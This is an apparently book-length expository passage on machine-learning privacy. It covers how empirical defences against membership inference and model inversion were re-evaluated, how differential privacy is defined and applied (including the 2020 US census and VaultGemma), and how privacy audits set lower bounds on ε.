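Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, measured this effect using 20,000 undefended models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's training images. They used the LiRA attack, which trains comparison models with and without the target record and tests which group the real model's behaviour resembles more. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 4% of members on average, but it succeeded 99.9% of the time for the most exposed image.

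The most exposed images had wrong labels or unusual content, such as a ship on land. A model that has learned what trucks look like will label a photograph of a person "truck" only if it has memorised that example.

Training thousands of models for every defence would take too much compute, so Aerni and colleagues trained only 64 per defence and inserted 500 canaries that imitate the most exposed records. The canaries have to be as vulnerable as the worst case. Even the 500 most exposed real images gave a rate of only 63% on the undefended models, because vulnerability drops quickly after the first few.

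### Five defences tested again

Aerni and colleagues applied this method to five defences:

- **HAMP** trains a model to be less confident and randomises the confidence scores it reports.
- **RelaxLoss** stops the training loss from falling below a set level.
- **SELENA** trains several teacher models on overlapping parts of the data. A student model then learns each example from teachers that never trained on it.
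- **Data-free distillation** trains a student on synthetic images labelled by a teacher that saw the real ones.
- **Self-supervised learning** learns visual features without labels, then adds a simple classifier. It is not mainly a privacy method, but it shows how a standard attack can miss leakage.

They compared these with DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise. The table lists true-positive rates at a 0.1% false-positive rate, first for LiRA on ordinary images, then for the adapted test on canaries.

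| Method | Ordinary images | Canaries | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.1% |
| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| Data-free distillation | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
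| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 4.8% | 63.2% | 91.8% |

Data-free distillation looked the safest of the five defences on ordinary images but was nearly the worst on canaries. Some of its advocates had argued for its privacy by showing that the synthetic images don't look like the real ones.

Two defences needed a different attack. HAMP scrambles the confidence scores but leaves the predicted class alone, so the researchers showed the model 18 shifted or mirrored copies of an image and recorded which ones it classified correctly. Against self-supervised learning, they checked whether the model produced unusually similar features for two altered copies of the same image, a sign that it had trained on that image. This version requires access to the model's internals.

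Testing SELENA required different canaries. Its designers had proved that the teachers reveal nothing about an example's membership when queried only on that example, but the student learns from their outputs on every example. If a mislabelled photograph has a near-duplicate in the data, teachers that did not train on the duplicate may have trained on the mislabelled photograph, and they pass its wrong label on to the student when queried on the duplicate. Mislabelled canaries alone gave a rate of 13.8%, and adding near-duplicates raised it to 52.7%. The designers had thought such pairs unlikely, but Aerni and colleagues found some in CIFAR-10.

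LiRA worked without modification against the other two defences once the researchers measured the right records. Choosing which records to test therefore mattered at least as much as designing a clever attack.

### The comparison with DP-SGD

None of the five original evaluations had included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Designers usually ran DP-SGD at settings that gave a meaningful guarantee but much lower accuracy, then argued that their own method was more practical. Aerni and colleagues considered this unfair, since the competing defences offered no guarantee. They used recent improvements to DP-SGD and reduced the noise until the model was accurate. This raised the privacy parameter ε above 3,000 for the medium setting and above 100 million for the high one, which made the formal guarantee meaningless. Even so, HAMP, the best of the five on canaries, leaked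 about ten times as much as DP-SGD at nearly the same accuracy.

This is good evidence against the five defences but weaker evidence for DP-SGD at those settings. With so little noise, DP-SGD is also an unproved defence, and a better attack might reveal more leakage. It also stopped working when the researchers raised its accuracy to about 92%, where it leaked more than SELENA did at 93%. All the experiments used one image dataset, and the canaries were artificial, so a hospital's most unusual patient may be easier or harder to detect than a mislabelled photograph.

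### Reconstructing faces

Defences against model inversion, one of the two attacks that IMY considered in the Swedish hospital case, have also passed weak tests. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) studies models that recognise celebrities. The attacker has the model's weights and an image generator trained on other people's faces, and adjusts the generated face until the model identifies it as the target with high confidence. A separate classifier is then used to test whether the face is recognisable as that person.

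Most evaluations had run this attack with its published settings, even against defences that interfere with the gradients it follows. Smith and colleagues changed the loss function and made the steps ten times larger, which multiplied the share of recognisable reconstructions on the FaceScrub dataset by between 1.16 and 6.59. The largest increase, from 10.5% to 69.2%, was for NegLS, a defence that makes the model overconfident. Its designers had tried a different loss and larger steps separately, but not together.

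The range comes from one network, ResNet-152, and leaves out a deliberately fragile model whose leakage stayed at 5.8%. On a second dataset, CelebA, leakage from NegLS rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%. Smith and colleagues report the best of three attacks, including the original, which is reasonable when estimating what a determined attacker could do but means the measured leakage could not fall. The results have no error bars. Random variation might explain some of the small increases, but it cannot plausibly explain one as large as the jump for NegLS.

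The researchers also applied the same two changes to every model, so the changes were less adaptive than the title suggests. Leakage from the undefended model rose as well, from 82.3% to 96.9%, so poor tuning of the standard attack was part of the problem. When they made the same changes to a second attack, leakage increased for only 3 of 13 models. Under the stronger attack, most of the defences still reduced leakage compared with no defence, but by less than their designers had reported.

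The scoring was also unreliable. For one model, the usual classifier recognised 43.0% of the reconstructed faces, while a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples recognised 90.1% of the same images. For the undefended model, the usual classifier recognised 82.3% and the adversarially trained one recognised 46.3%.

### The case for defences without a proof

A protection can still be useful without a proof. *Formal versus Empirical Approaches to Data Anonymity* (Francis, 2019) compares privacy research with cryptography. AES, the standard cipher for encrypting large amounts of data, has no proof that breaking it requires solving a known hard problem. People use it because it is fast and has survived decades of attacks. Aerni and colleagues make the same comparison and accept that giving up a proof for a practical advantage can be sensible.

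Francis also argued that proofs had produced few usable tools. A Harvard tool for differential privacy, set to ε = 0.5, let an analyst compute only three histograms and two averages from a dataset before permanently refusing further queries. Another tool, at ε = 2, replaced every value in a table of 5,369 rows with an asterisk.

The alternative was Diffix, which Francis invented and sold through a company he co-founded, Aircloak. Diffix sits between an analyst and a database. It rejects or modifies queries that resemble known attacks, withholds answers about very few people, and adds noise to the rest. The noise is "sticky", so if 40 patients have diabetes and Diffix answers 42, it answers 42 every time, and an analyst can't average the noise away by repeating the question. Aircloak published how the system worked and paid bounties to people who could break it.

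Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim used Aircloak's bounty programme to reconstruct private values from the answers to many overlapping queries. In 2019, researchers led by Andrea Gadotti at Imperial College London exploited the sticky noise that Aircloak's system added to its answers. The noise depended partly on which people matched a query, so it revealed information about them, and the attack inferred private attributes with more than 93% accuracy on four real datasets. Aircloak responded by restricting queries and releasing new versions.

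Francis had expected this kind of arms race and considered it manageable. The bounties did reveal weaknesses, as InstaHide's public challenge had. But Francis conceded that only a handful of people had studied Diffix, which was less than three years old, while hundreds of researchers had studied AES and similar ciphers. Diffix's task is also harder than a cipher's, because it has to give useful answers to the same person it is protecting the data from, while a cipher only has to hide a message from people without the key. Each new restriction also removes some of the flexibility that was Diffix's main advantage over differential privacy.

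An unproved defence is easier to justify when its operator can change it after someone finds an attack. Aircloak could block a dangerous query the next day, although it could not take back answers it had already given. A hospital that publishes encoded scans cannot protect them later, because anyone who downloaded them can wait for a better attack.

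## What does differential privacy promise?

Differential privacy was designed to protect data even against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. It grew out of a 2003 proof by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim that anyone who receives enough accurate statistics about a database can reconstruct most of it.

Two statistics can be enough to expose one person. Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of asking a medical database how many people have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. The difference between the answers shows whether X has the trait. Banning questions about small groups would not prevent this, because both questions cover nearly everyone in the database.

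Dinur and Nissim proved that adding a small error to each of the database's answers is not enough. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the argument. Suppose a database holds a secret "yes" or "no" for each of 100 people, and every answer it gives is within 5 of the truth. The attacker asks, for every possible group, how many people have a "yes", then picks any list of 100 guesses that fits all the answers to within 5.

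At least 80 of the guesses in that list must be right. Suppose the list had "no" for 11 people whose real value is "yes". The attacker asked about the group made up of exactly those 11 people, and the database must have answered at least 6. The count from the list would be 0, which is too far from that answer, so the attacker would have rejected the list. The list therefore has at most 10 mistakes of this kind and, by the same reasoning, at most 10 of the opposite kind.

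This version of the attack is impractical because even 100 people form 2¹⁰⁰ groups to ask about. A faster attack uses random questions, and the number it needs is proportional to the number of people, n. It works only if the errors are well below √n, which is 1,000 for a million people. Larger errors stop this attack but don't guarantee privacy. For example, a database that answered every question from the same random half of its records would prevent full reconstruction but could still expose everyone in that half.

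Dwork and Roth stress that the limit applies to every method of protecting data. A data holder has to trade the accuracy and number of its answers against privacy, which requires a way to measure the privacy lost.

### The definition

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the revised version of a 2006 paper, provide that measure. In its most widely used form, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible outputs:

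Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the whole procedure, such as training a model, including its random choices. D and D′ could be a hospital's records with and without Maria's. S is anything an attacker might look for in the output, such as a model that is unusually confident about Maria's diagnosis. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than e^0.1 ≈ 1.105 times as likely with Maria's record as without it. The same bound holds with D and D′ swapped, so no outcome can be much less likely with her record either.

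The term δ allows a small exception to the guarantee, and δ has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the dataset. A procedure that published each person's full record with probability δ would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0. With a million people and δ = 1/1,000, it would publish about a thousand records. Dwork and colleagues discuss a similar procedure and reject the "lottery" philosophy behind it.

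Randomised response, a survey method from 1965, is the simplest differentially private procedure and predates the definition. Each person privately flips a coin before answering an embarrassing question. If it lands heads, they tell the truth. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A person therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4 if their true answer is "yes" and 1/4 if it is "no". The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1 (Cyffers, 2025, *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*).

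The researcher can still estimate how many people would truthfully answer "yes". If the true answer is "yes" for 300 of 1,000 people, about 225 of them will say so, and about 175 of the others will also say "yes". The researcher subtracts the 250 "yes" answers expected from the coins alone from the total of 400, then doubles the remaining 150 to get an estimate of 300. The typical error is about 27 people.

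A trusted data holder can do much better by collecting the true answers and adding noise once, to the total. Dwork and colleagues use Laplace noise, whose probability density falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit of distance from zero. One person changes the count by at most 1, so the probability of any published figure changes by at most that factor. At ε = ln 3, the typical error is 1.3 people instead of 27. The noise has to grow in proportion to the most that one person can change the result, which is called the sensitivity, so hiding a single enormous hospital bill takes a lot of noise.

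### From ε to an attacker's certainty

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Maria's record was in the data. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε when δ = 0. Even odds become at most e^ε to 1, which is a probability of:

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The limit depends heavily on what the attacker believed beforehand:

| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 0.1% |
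|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.73% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 74.9% |
| 16 | 99.99999% | 99.99% |

The definition also limits the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, the stricter score that Aerni and colleagues used. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, give the general inequalities, from which it follows that:

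true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

At ε = 1, an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of outsiders can correctly flag a member at most 0.27% of the time, plus δ. The limit holds for each person separately, so it also covers the mislabelled photographs and unusual patients hidden in average scores.

### Why large values often resist attacks

At ε = 8, the guarantee allows an attacker to become almost certain whether a record was in the training data, yet models trained at that level usually resist the best membership inference attacks. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls guarantees at ε of 7 or more "essentially vacuous" but notes that companies often use such values.

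Their explanation is that real attackers know much less than the definition allows. The guarantee has to hold even if the attacker knows every record except Maria's, and even for the dataset that is hardest to protect. Lowy and colleagues analysed an attacker who knows only that the data are a random half of some larger group. In one simulation with extreme outliers, a procedure with ε = 10 protected people against this attacker as well as ε = 0.123 would, which limits the attacker's certainty to 53%. But the simulated datasets held six records each, and the procedure chose one option from a short list. The simulation makes the explanation plausible without showing how much protection people get when a large neural network is trained on their data.

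The number of possible answers also matters. Cyffers imagines a survey that asks people for their favourite emoji out of 3,790 and reports the true answer 75% of the time. This protects people about as well as the coin-flip survey if the attacker starts with no idea of the answer. But it has ε = 9.3, because the survey is thousands of times likelier to report the true emoji than any other particular one. An attacker who had already narrowed the choice to two emojis would be almost certain of the answer if the survey reported one of them, which would happen about 75% of the time.

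The usual calculation of ε for a trained model also assumes that the attacker sees every noisy update during training. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that a customer who queries a chatbot sees only its answers. The assumption is more realistic in federated learning, where the server has access to every round of training.

At large ε, the evidence for privacy is mostly that known attacks fail. That evidence is stronger than it was for HAMP or MemGuard, because clipping and noise act on every record, but a new attack could overturn it in the same way.

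### Outside knowledge, later processing and repeated use

Differential privacy has three properties that an arrangement of parts and data flows does not provide by itself.

The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, because the probabilities in the definition come only from the procedure's own random choices. Dwork and Roth apply this to the Netflix case. If Netflix had released its data with differential privacy, the Internet Movie Database would have helped an attacker no more against a subscriber in the data than against someone who wasn't in it.

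Once a procedure has produced a differentially private output, no later processing can make that output less private without going back to the data. If a language model was trained with differential privacy, the guarantee therefore covers every answer it gives about its training data, including answers to prompts nobody has tried yet.

Finally, the losses add up predictably. Two analyses with ε = 0.5 have a combined ε of at most 1, even if an attacker designs the second after seeing the first. If two hospitals with some of the same patients each publish statistics at ε, those patients have a guarantee of 2ε, even if the hospitals don't coordinate. k-anonymity doesn't have this property. One table might narrow a neighbour's diagnosis to flu or HIV, and another to HIV or cancer. Each table hides her among several people, but together they reveal that she has HIV.

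A data holder can therefore set a limit on total privacy loss, called a privacy budget, and stop answering queries when it runs out. This drawback explains why the tool Francis described permanently refused further queries after a handful of statistics.

Adding up ε is wasteful over thousands of steps, so many systems keep accounts in another unit. Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), in the form that Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke gave it in 2016, requires the Rényi divergence of order α between M(D) and M(D′), a measure of how far apart two distributions are, to stay below ρα for every α > 1. It converts to the usual guarantee for any chosen δ:

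ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

The values of ρ add across releases. At δ = 10⁻⁶, one release with ρ = 0.1 has ε ≈ 2.5. Ten such releases have ρ = 1 and ε ≈ 8.4, whereas adding the ten values of ε would give about 25.

### Training a model with DP-SGD

Training a neural network involves thousands of steps, and nobody can say exactly how much one example affects the final weights. DP-SGD avoids the problem by limiting each example's effect at every step:

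1. **Sample.** Include each training example in the batch independently, with a small fixed probability.
2. **Compute.** Calculate a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. **Clip.** Shrink any gradient longer than a limit C to length C, and leave shorter ones alone.
4. **Add noise.** Add up the clipped gradients, then add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
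5. **Update.** Divide by the expected batch size and change the weights as in ordinary training.
6. **Account.** Add this step's privacy loss to the running total.

Suppose C = 1 and the batch contains two examples with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). The first has length 5, so clipping reduces it to (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5 and stays the same. The sum is (0.9, 1.2), and removing either example would move it by at most 1. With σ = 1, noise of about that size hides the change.

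In a batch of two, that noise would also hide any useful pattern. If 100,000 examples mostly push the model in the same direction, their sum is much larger than the noise. DP-SGD therefore works best with very large batches, and it learns patterns shared by many examples much better than details that occur in only one. The random sampling also helps protect privacy, because an attacker can't tell whether Maria's record was in a given batch.

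Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, proved a lower bound on the noise DP-SGD needs. For one pass through shuffled data in M steps, the noise level σ must be at least 1/√(2 ln M) to keep the worst-case attacker from having a substantial advantage. With 1,000 steps, the threshold is σ = 0.27. Below it, an attacker who sees every noisy update can classify both members and non-members correctly about 72% of the time. Noise at the threshold already reduced model accuracy substantially in their experiments, and reaching the threshold doesn't guarantee strong privacy. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the problem to the powerful attacker that the definition assumes. Assuming a weaker attacker might allow less noise, but the guarantee would lose some of the generality that makes it attractive.

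### What it leaves unprotected

Differential privacy does not keep facts about a population secret. If a study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, an insurer may raise premiums for every smoker it knows about. This harms smokers who took part in the study, but the study would have reached the same conclusion without any one of their records. Dwork and Roth count this as learning about the world, not as a leak. Someone who considers the inference harmful needs a different protection, such as a law against using it.

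Groups get weaker protection than individuals. Removing a family of four changes four records, so a guarantee of ε = 1 for each person becomes ε = 4 for the family. Similarly, if four relatives' files mention the same inherited disease, the guarantee for that fact is ε = 4, because removing one file leaves the other three.

Differential privacy also does not hide data from whoever runs the procedure. Dwork and colleagues assume a trusted curator who holds the real data, and the operator of DP-SGD sees every example. Randomised response does not require a trusted curator, because people add the noise before they answer, but in the survey of 1,000 people it made the error about twenty times as large. The guarantee also depends on the software implementing the definition correctly, which it has sometimes failed to do.

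### The 2020 US census

The most public argument about differential privacy began when the US Census Bureau attacked its own data. The Bureau had protected the 2010 census partly by swapping some households' records between neighbourhoods. In 2018 it used a set of published 2010 tables to reconstruct a record for each of the country's 309 million residents, listing census block (the smallest census area, often a single city block), sex, age, race and ethnicity. About 46% of the reconstructed records exactly matched a confidential record, and 71% matched when age was allowed to differ by a year. The Bureau then linked the reconstructed records to commercial databases containing names, and confirmed correct matches for 52 million people, or 17% of the population. Cohen and colleagues credit the experiment with motivating the Bureau to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census.

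The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected in 2022 that the experiment had no control group. In a block of several hundred people, an invented 34-year-old man will often match a real one. They simulated how many matches would occur by chance and concluded that chance could explain most of the matches the Bureau had found. The same year, Paul Francis, the inventor of Diffix, made the related criticism that the Bureau had counted inferences from a block's overall makeup as breaches. Guessing that everyone belongs to the largest racial group on their block was more precise than the Bureau's attack, and it also worked on the new, differentially private data. Francis did not regard this as a flaw in the 2020 protection, since census tables exist to describe neighbourhoods.

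John Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist at the time of the experiment, and colleagues replied with a narrower analysis. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, the published tables allowed only one solution, so an attacker could be sure the reconstruction was right without seeing any confidential data. Within those blocks, they looked at 3.4 million people who were each the only person of their age and sex in the block and who differed from its most common race and ethnicity. The attack inferred these people's race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy, whereas guessing the most common race and ethnicity in the block would have been wrong for all of them.

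The critics were right that the headline figures counted lucky guesses along with real leaks. The reply is still convincing because it tests the attack on the people for whom the simple guess fails. Both sides ended up asking what a release reveals beyond the general pattern, and differential privacy makes the same comparison. The harm the attack could do is less clear, because the attack mainly reveals the race and ethnicity of someone whose age, sex and address the attacker already knows.

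Much of the remaining dispute was about accuracy. Local governments, demographers and people who draw voting districts complained that the noise distorted counts for small areas, and the Bureau raised the privacy budget before it released the data. It published state population totals, which determine seats in Congress, without any noise. For the tables about people used in redistricting, it settled on ρ = 2.56, which it converted to ε = 17.14 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. (The formula above gives 17.9; the Bureau used a tighter conversion.) By itself, an ε of 17 puts almost no limit on a worst-case attacker. Many people criticised this number, which they could do because the Bureau had published it instead of just claiming that its tables were confidential.

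### What private training costs a language model

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with a billion weights that Google trained with DP-SGD from the start. It was the largest open model trained this way when Google released it in September 2025. The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps with batches of about 518,000 sequences.

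Differential privacy greatly reduced VaultGemma's quality. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a newer model of similar size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. All scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
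| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna (2025), announcing VaultGemma on Google's research blog, put the gap at roughly five years of progress. The biggest relative loss was in recalling facts, as one would expect from a method that suppresses rare details. They explain that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can learn one that occurs in many.

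Repetition also weakens the privacy. The training data could include up to seven copies of the same document, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For a passage with five copies, ε = 2 becomes ε = 10, with a larger δ.

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million sequences, checking whether the model would continue 50 tokens of each with the next 50, and found no memorisation. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, repeated the test on some 14,000 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly. Of two models trained without differential privacy, Gemma 2 2B, which used a similar training recipe, reproduced 10.9%, and Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 10.7%. The two tests are compatible, since Google's random sample probably contained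 few heavily repeated passages. As Diwan and colleagues acknowledge, the result does not break the guarantee, which never covered repeated text. The guarantee therefore does not cover a person's address if it appears on dozens of web pages.

Many developers apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune a model, or train it further on a smaller dataset. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) does this for a model that completes programmers' code. This takes less computation than applying differential privacy throughout training, but it protects only the second dataset. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model private gives a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised personal information during its original training.

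Fine-tuning has a cost as well. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, took GPT-J, a model whose training data ended in 2020, and fine-tuned it on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 355 about AI and science that were not in its original training data. They then gave it the titles of those 355 articles and asked it to write the text. An automated checker compared each claim with the real article. The figures are average percentages of supported claims:

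| Training | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned, no privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

On AI topics, which were mostly new to the model, private training at ε = 8 erased the benefit of fine-tuning. The differences were only a few points, and for AI topics at ε = 16 the gap from non-private training was not statistically significant. Human raters saw a bigger effect. In the better articles, they found support for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the ε = 16 model's. The private models also made up false facts in place of the ones they had failed to learn. Developers could easily miss this, because the private models often did better on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

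Teaching a model which answers people prefer seems to be harder still. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026), a model trained with ε = 16 picked the preferred answer 55% of the time, compared with 64% after ordinary training and 50% for guessing. Private training also took six times as long. The losses on standard language tests are smaller, typically several points according to *DP-SelFT* (2026). There was hardly any loss for the synthetic film reviews that Meeus and colleagues generated at ε = 8. Private training reduces performance much less when the task depends on patterns that thousands of examples share, such as the tone of a bad review, than when it depends on details.

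### The argument over choosing ε

Dwork and colleagues left the choice of ε to policy, and no standard value has emerged. Critics see this as a weakness of the whole approach. If nobody can say whether an ε of 1 or 10 is safe, and companies pick whatever value keeps their product accurate, the mathematics may add little except prestige.

Cyffers replies that the difficulty comes from privacy itself. Assessing privacy honestly requires estimating how likely a leak is and how much it would matter in a particular setting, and people are bad at judging such probabilities. A method without an ε has the same problem, but the problem is harder to see. Cyffers fears that the complaint pushes decision-makers towards unsafe alternatives, and the record of distance tests and disguised images supports that fear.

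Cyffers also thinks that researchers have become too attached to small values of ε. An image classifier trained entirely with differential privacy at ε = 8 reaches 39.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with about 90% without it. Researchers can report far better results by training first on "public" data and counting only the fine-tuning toward ε. But the public images sometimes overlap with the supposedly private ones, so the small ε understates the exposure.

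This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't help a hospital choose epsilon. For a public release involving sensitive records, an epsilon near 1 gives a meaningful guarantee on its own. An epsilon of 8 or more needs support from testing with strong attacks on the most exposed records, and the hospital should describe the result as tested rather than proved.

Comparing values of ε is also risky unless the guarantees cover the same unit. VaultGemma's guarantee is ε = 2 for each training sequence, so someone whose writing fills 50 sequences has a guarantee of only ε = 100 for all of it together. A guarantee of ε = 8 per person would protect them more strongly.

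## How do differential privacy guarantees fail in practice, and how are they tested?

A procedure that meets the definition of differential privacy provably limits what an attacker can learn, and nobody has broken that proof. But a company that advertises a model with ε = 2 is also claiming that its code does what the proof describes, that the proof's assumptions match how it trained the model, and that ε = 2 is enough protection for the people in the data. All three claims have turned out to be wrong in real software, including synthetic-data generators that read their column ranges from private records.

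A privacy audit looks for such failures by attacking the system and using the attack's success rate to measure the privacy loss.

### From an attack to a lower bound

Rearranging the earlier limit on an attack's true-positive rate (TPR) at a given false-positive rate (FPR) gives the smallest ε that is consistent with the attack:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose an auditor trains many models, half with Maria's record and half without, and guesses from each model whether her record was in the data. The auditor guesses "in" for 40% of the models that used the record and for 1% of those that didn't. If δ is negligible, ε is at least ln(0.40/0.01), or about 3.7. A claim of ε = 2 would therefore be false, because at ε = 2 an attack with a 1% false-positive rate could detect the record at most 7.4% of the time.

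*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) shows that the "out" guesses give a second bound. Here the auditor guesses "out" correctly for 99% of the models trained without the record and wrongly for 60% of those trained with it, so ε is at least ln(0.99/0.60), or about 0.5. The auditor reports the larger of the two bounds.

These rates come from a limited number of models, so luck can distort them. Auditors usually allow for this with the Clopper-Pearson method, which calculates the range of true rates that fits the observed counts. They then put the lowest plausible true-positive rate and the highest plausible false-positive rate into the formula. The table shows the effect on the example, at 95% confidence:

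| Models of each kind | Lowest plausible TPR | Highest plausible FPR | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30.3% | 5.4% | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 36.9% | 1.8% | 3.0 |

With 100 models of each kind, the audit can't refute a claim of ε = 2. With 1,000, it can.

A differential privacy guarantee must hold for every attack and every pair of datasets that differ in one record, so an audit can disprove it with a single counterexample but can never prove it. If the audit finds no violation, a better attack or a more unusual record might still reveal one. A proof gives an upper limit on ε, while an audit gives a lower limit. If the lower limit exceeds the upper limit, the proof or the code is wrong, apart from the small chance of error that the audit's confidence level allows.

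### Six attackers against the same guarantee

The result of an audit depends heavily on what the auditor lets the attacker do. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested DP-SGD against six attackers of increasing power, mostly with 1,000 trials each. With that many trials, even a perfect attack can't prove that ε is above 5.60.

The weakest attacker could only query the finished model and tried to detect an ordinary record in its training data. Against an image classifier trained with ε = 4, this attacker had a true-positive rate of 1.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%, which gave a lower bound on ε of 0.31. The next attacker designed a record to be easy to detect, which raised the bound. Access to every intermediate model raised it only slightly further. Stronger attackers changed the record at each step or inserted a gradient of their own choosing. The strongest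 also chose the whole dataset and set the learning rate to zero, so that no other record would disturb the signal. This attacker achieved a lower bound of 3.6, close to the proved limit of 4.

The first attacker's figure was therefore low because of the attacker's limitations, and it did not show that the proof was too pessimistic. The strongest attacker is unrealistic for a company that releases only the finished model, but less so in federated learning, where participants can submit any gradient they like. A vendor who reports only the result of a weak attack gives reason for optimism about that attacker, but does not show that a smaller ε applies.

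### Audits with fewer training runs

Training thousands of models is too expensive for most developers. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) reduced the number of training runs to two by treating each training step as a separate test. At every step, the auditor computes one noisy update with a canary gradient and one without. The canary gradient is zero everywhere except at a single weight, where it is as large as clipping allows. The auditor then checks how closely each update points in the canary's direction.

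The method also uses the known shape of the noise. A general audit has to observe very rare mistakes directly, but an auditor who knows the noise is Gaussian can estimate how rare they are from the common ones. In one test, 1,000 observations were enough for an accurate estimate, whereas the general formula needed 100 million. For models with a proved ε of 8, the method measured an ε between 5.80 and 7.14, depending on the data and the network.

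The same researchers tried an attacker who sees only the finished model. They trained 2,000 models, and their best lower bound on ε was about 1.6 when the guarantee was ε = 8. Models trained with clipping but no noise had almost no protection, since their measured ε was at least 23.4 even with the tightest clipping.

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) tests a privacy claim by training the model only once. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it. After training, the auditor guesses the result of each coin flip, and may skip the unclear ones. If δ is negligible, each guess has at most an 88.1% chance of being right at ε = 2, the same limit as for an attacker who starts from even odds. An auditor who makes 1,000 guesses should get about 881 right at most, give or take a few dozen. If 950 are right,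 the claim that ε = 2 is false. The guesses aren't independent, because all the canaries influence the same model, but Steinke and colleagues proved that the limit on the number of correct guesses still holds. Using an attacker who saw every update, they measured an ε of at least 1.8 for a model with a proved ε of 4. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

Attacks on finished models have also improved. The privacy proof for DP-SGD holds for any starting weights, so Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, chose weights that made the canary easier to detect. At a proved ε of 10, they measured empirical ε values of 7.21 and 6.95 on samples of 1,000 images from two datasets, and 6.48 and 4.96 on the full datasets.

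Recent work has concentrated on making single-run audits more sensitive. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines the canaries' scores directly, because turning each score into a yes-or-no guess loses information. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) designs canaries that are easier to detect, but its lower bounds can still be far below the proved values. With canaries adapted to DP-SGD, the average lower bound was 0.98 at a proved ε of 10 and close to zero at ε = 1. According to *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025), this gap seems to remain for some algorithms however much data the auditor has.

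*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) removes the need to insert canaries at random, so an auditor, such as a regulator or customer, can examine a model that somebody else has already trained. Without random assignment, however, the records inside and outside the training data may differ in other ways, and the auditor has to correct for these differences. If the outside records are all newer, for example, an attack may detect their age instead of their absence from training.

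### Audits that claimed too much

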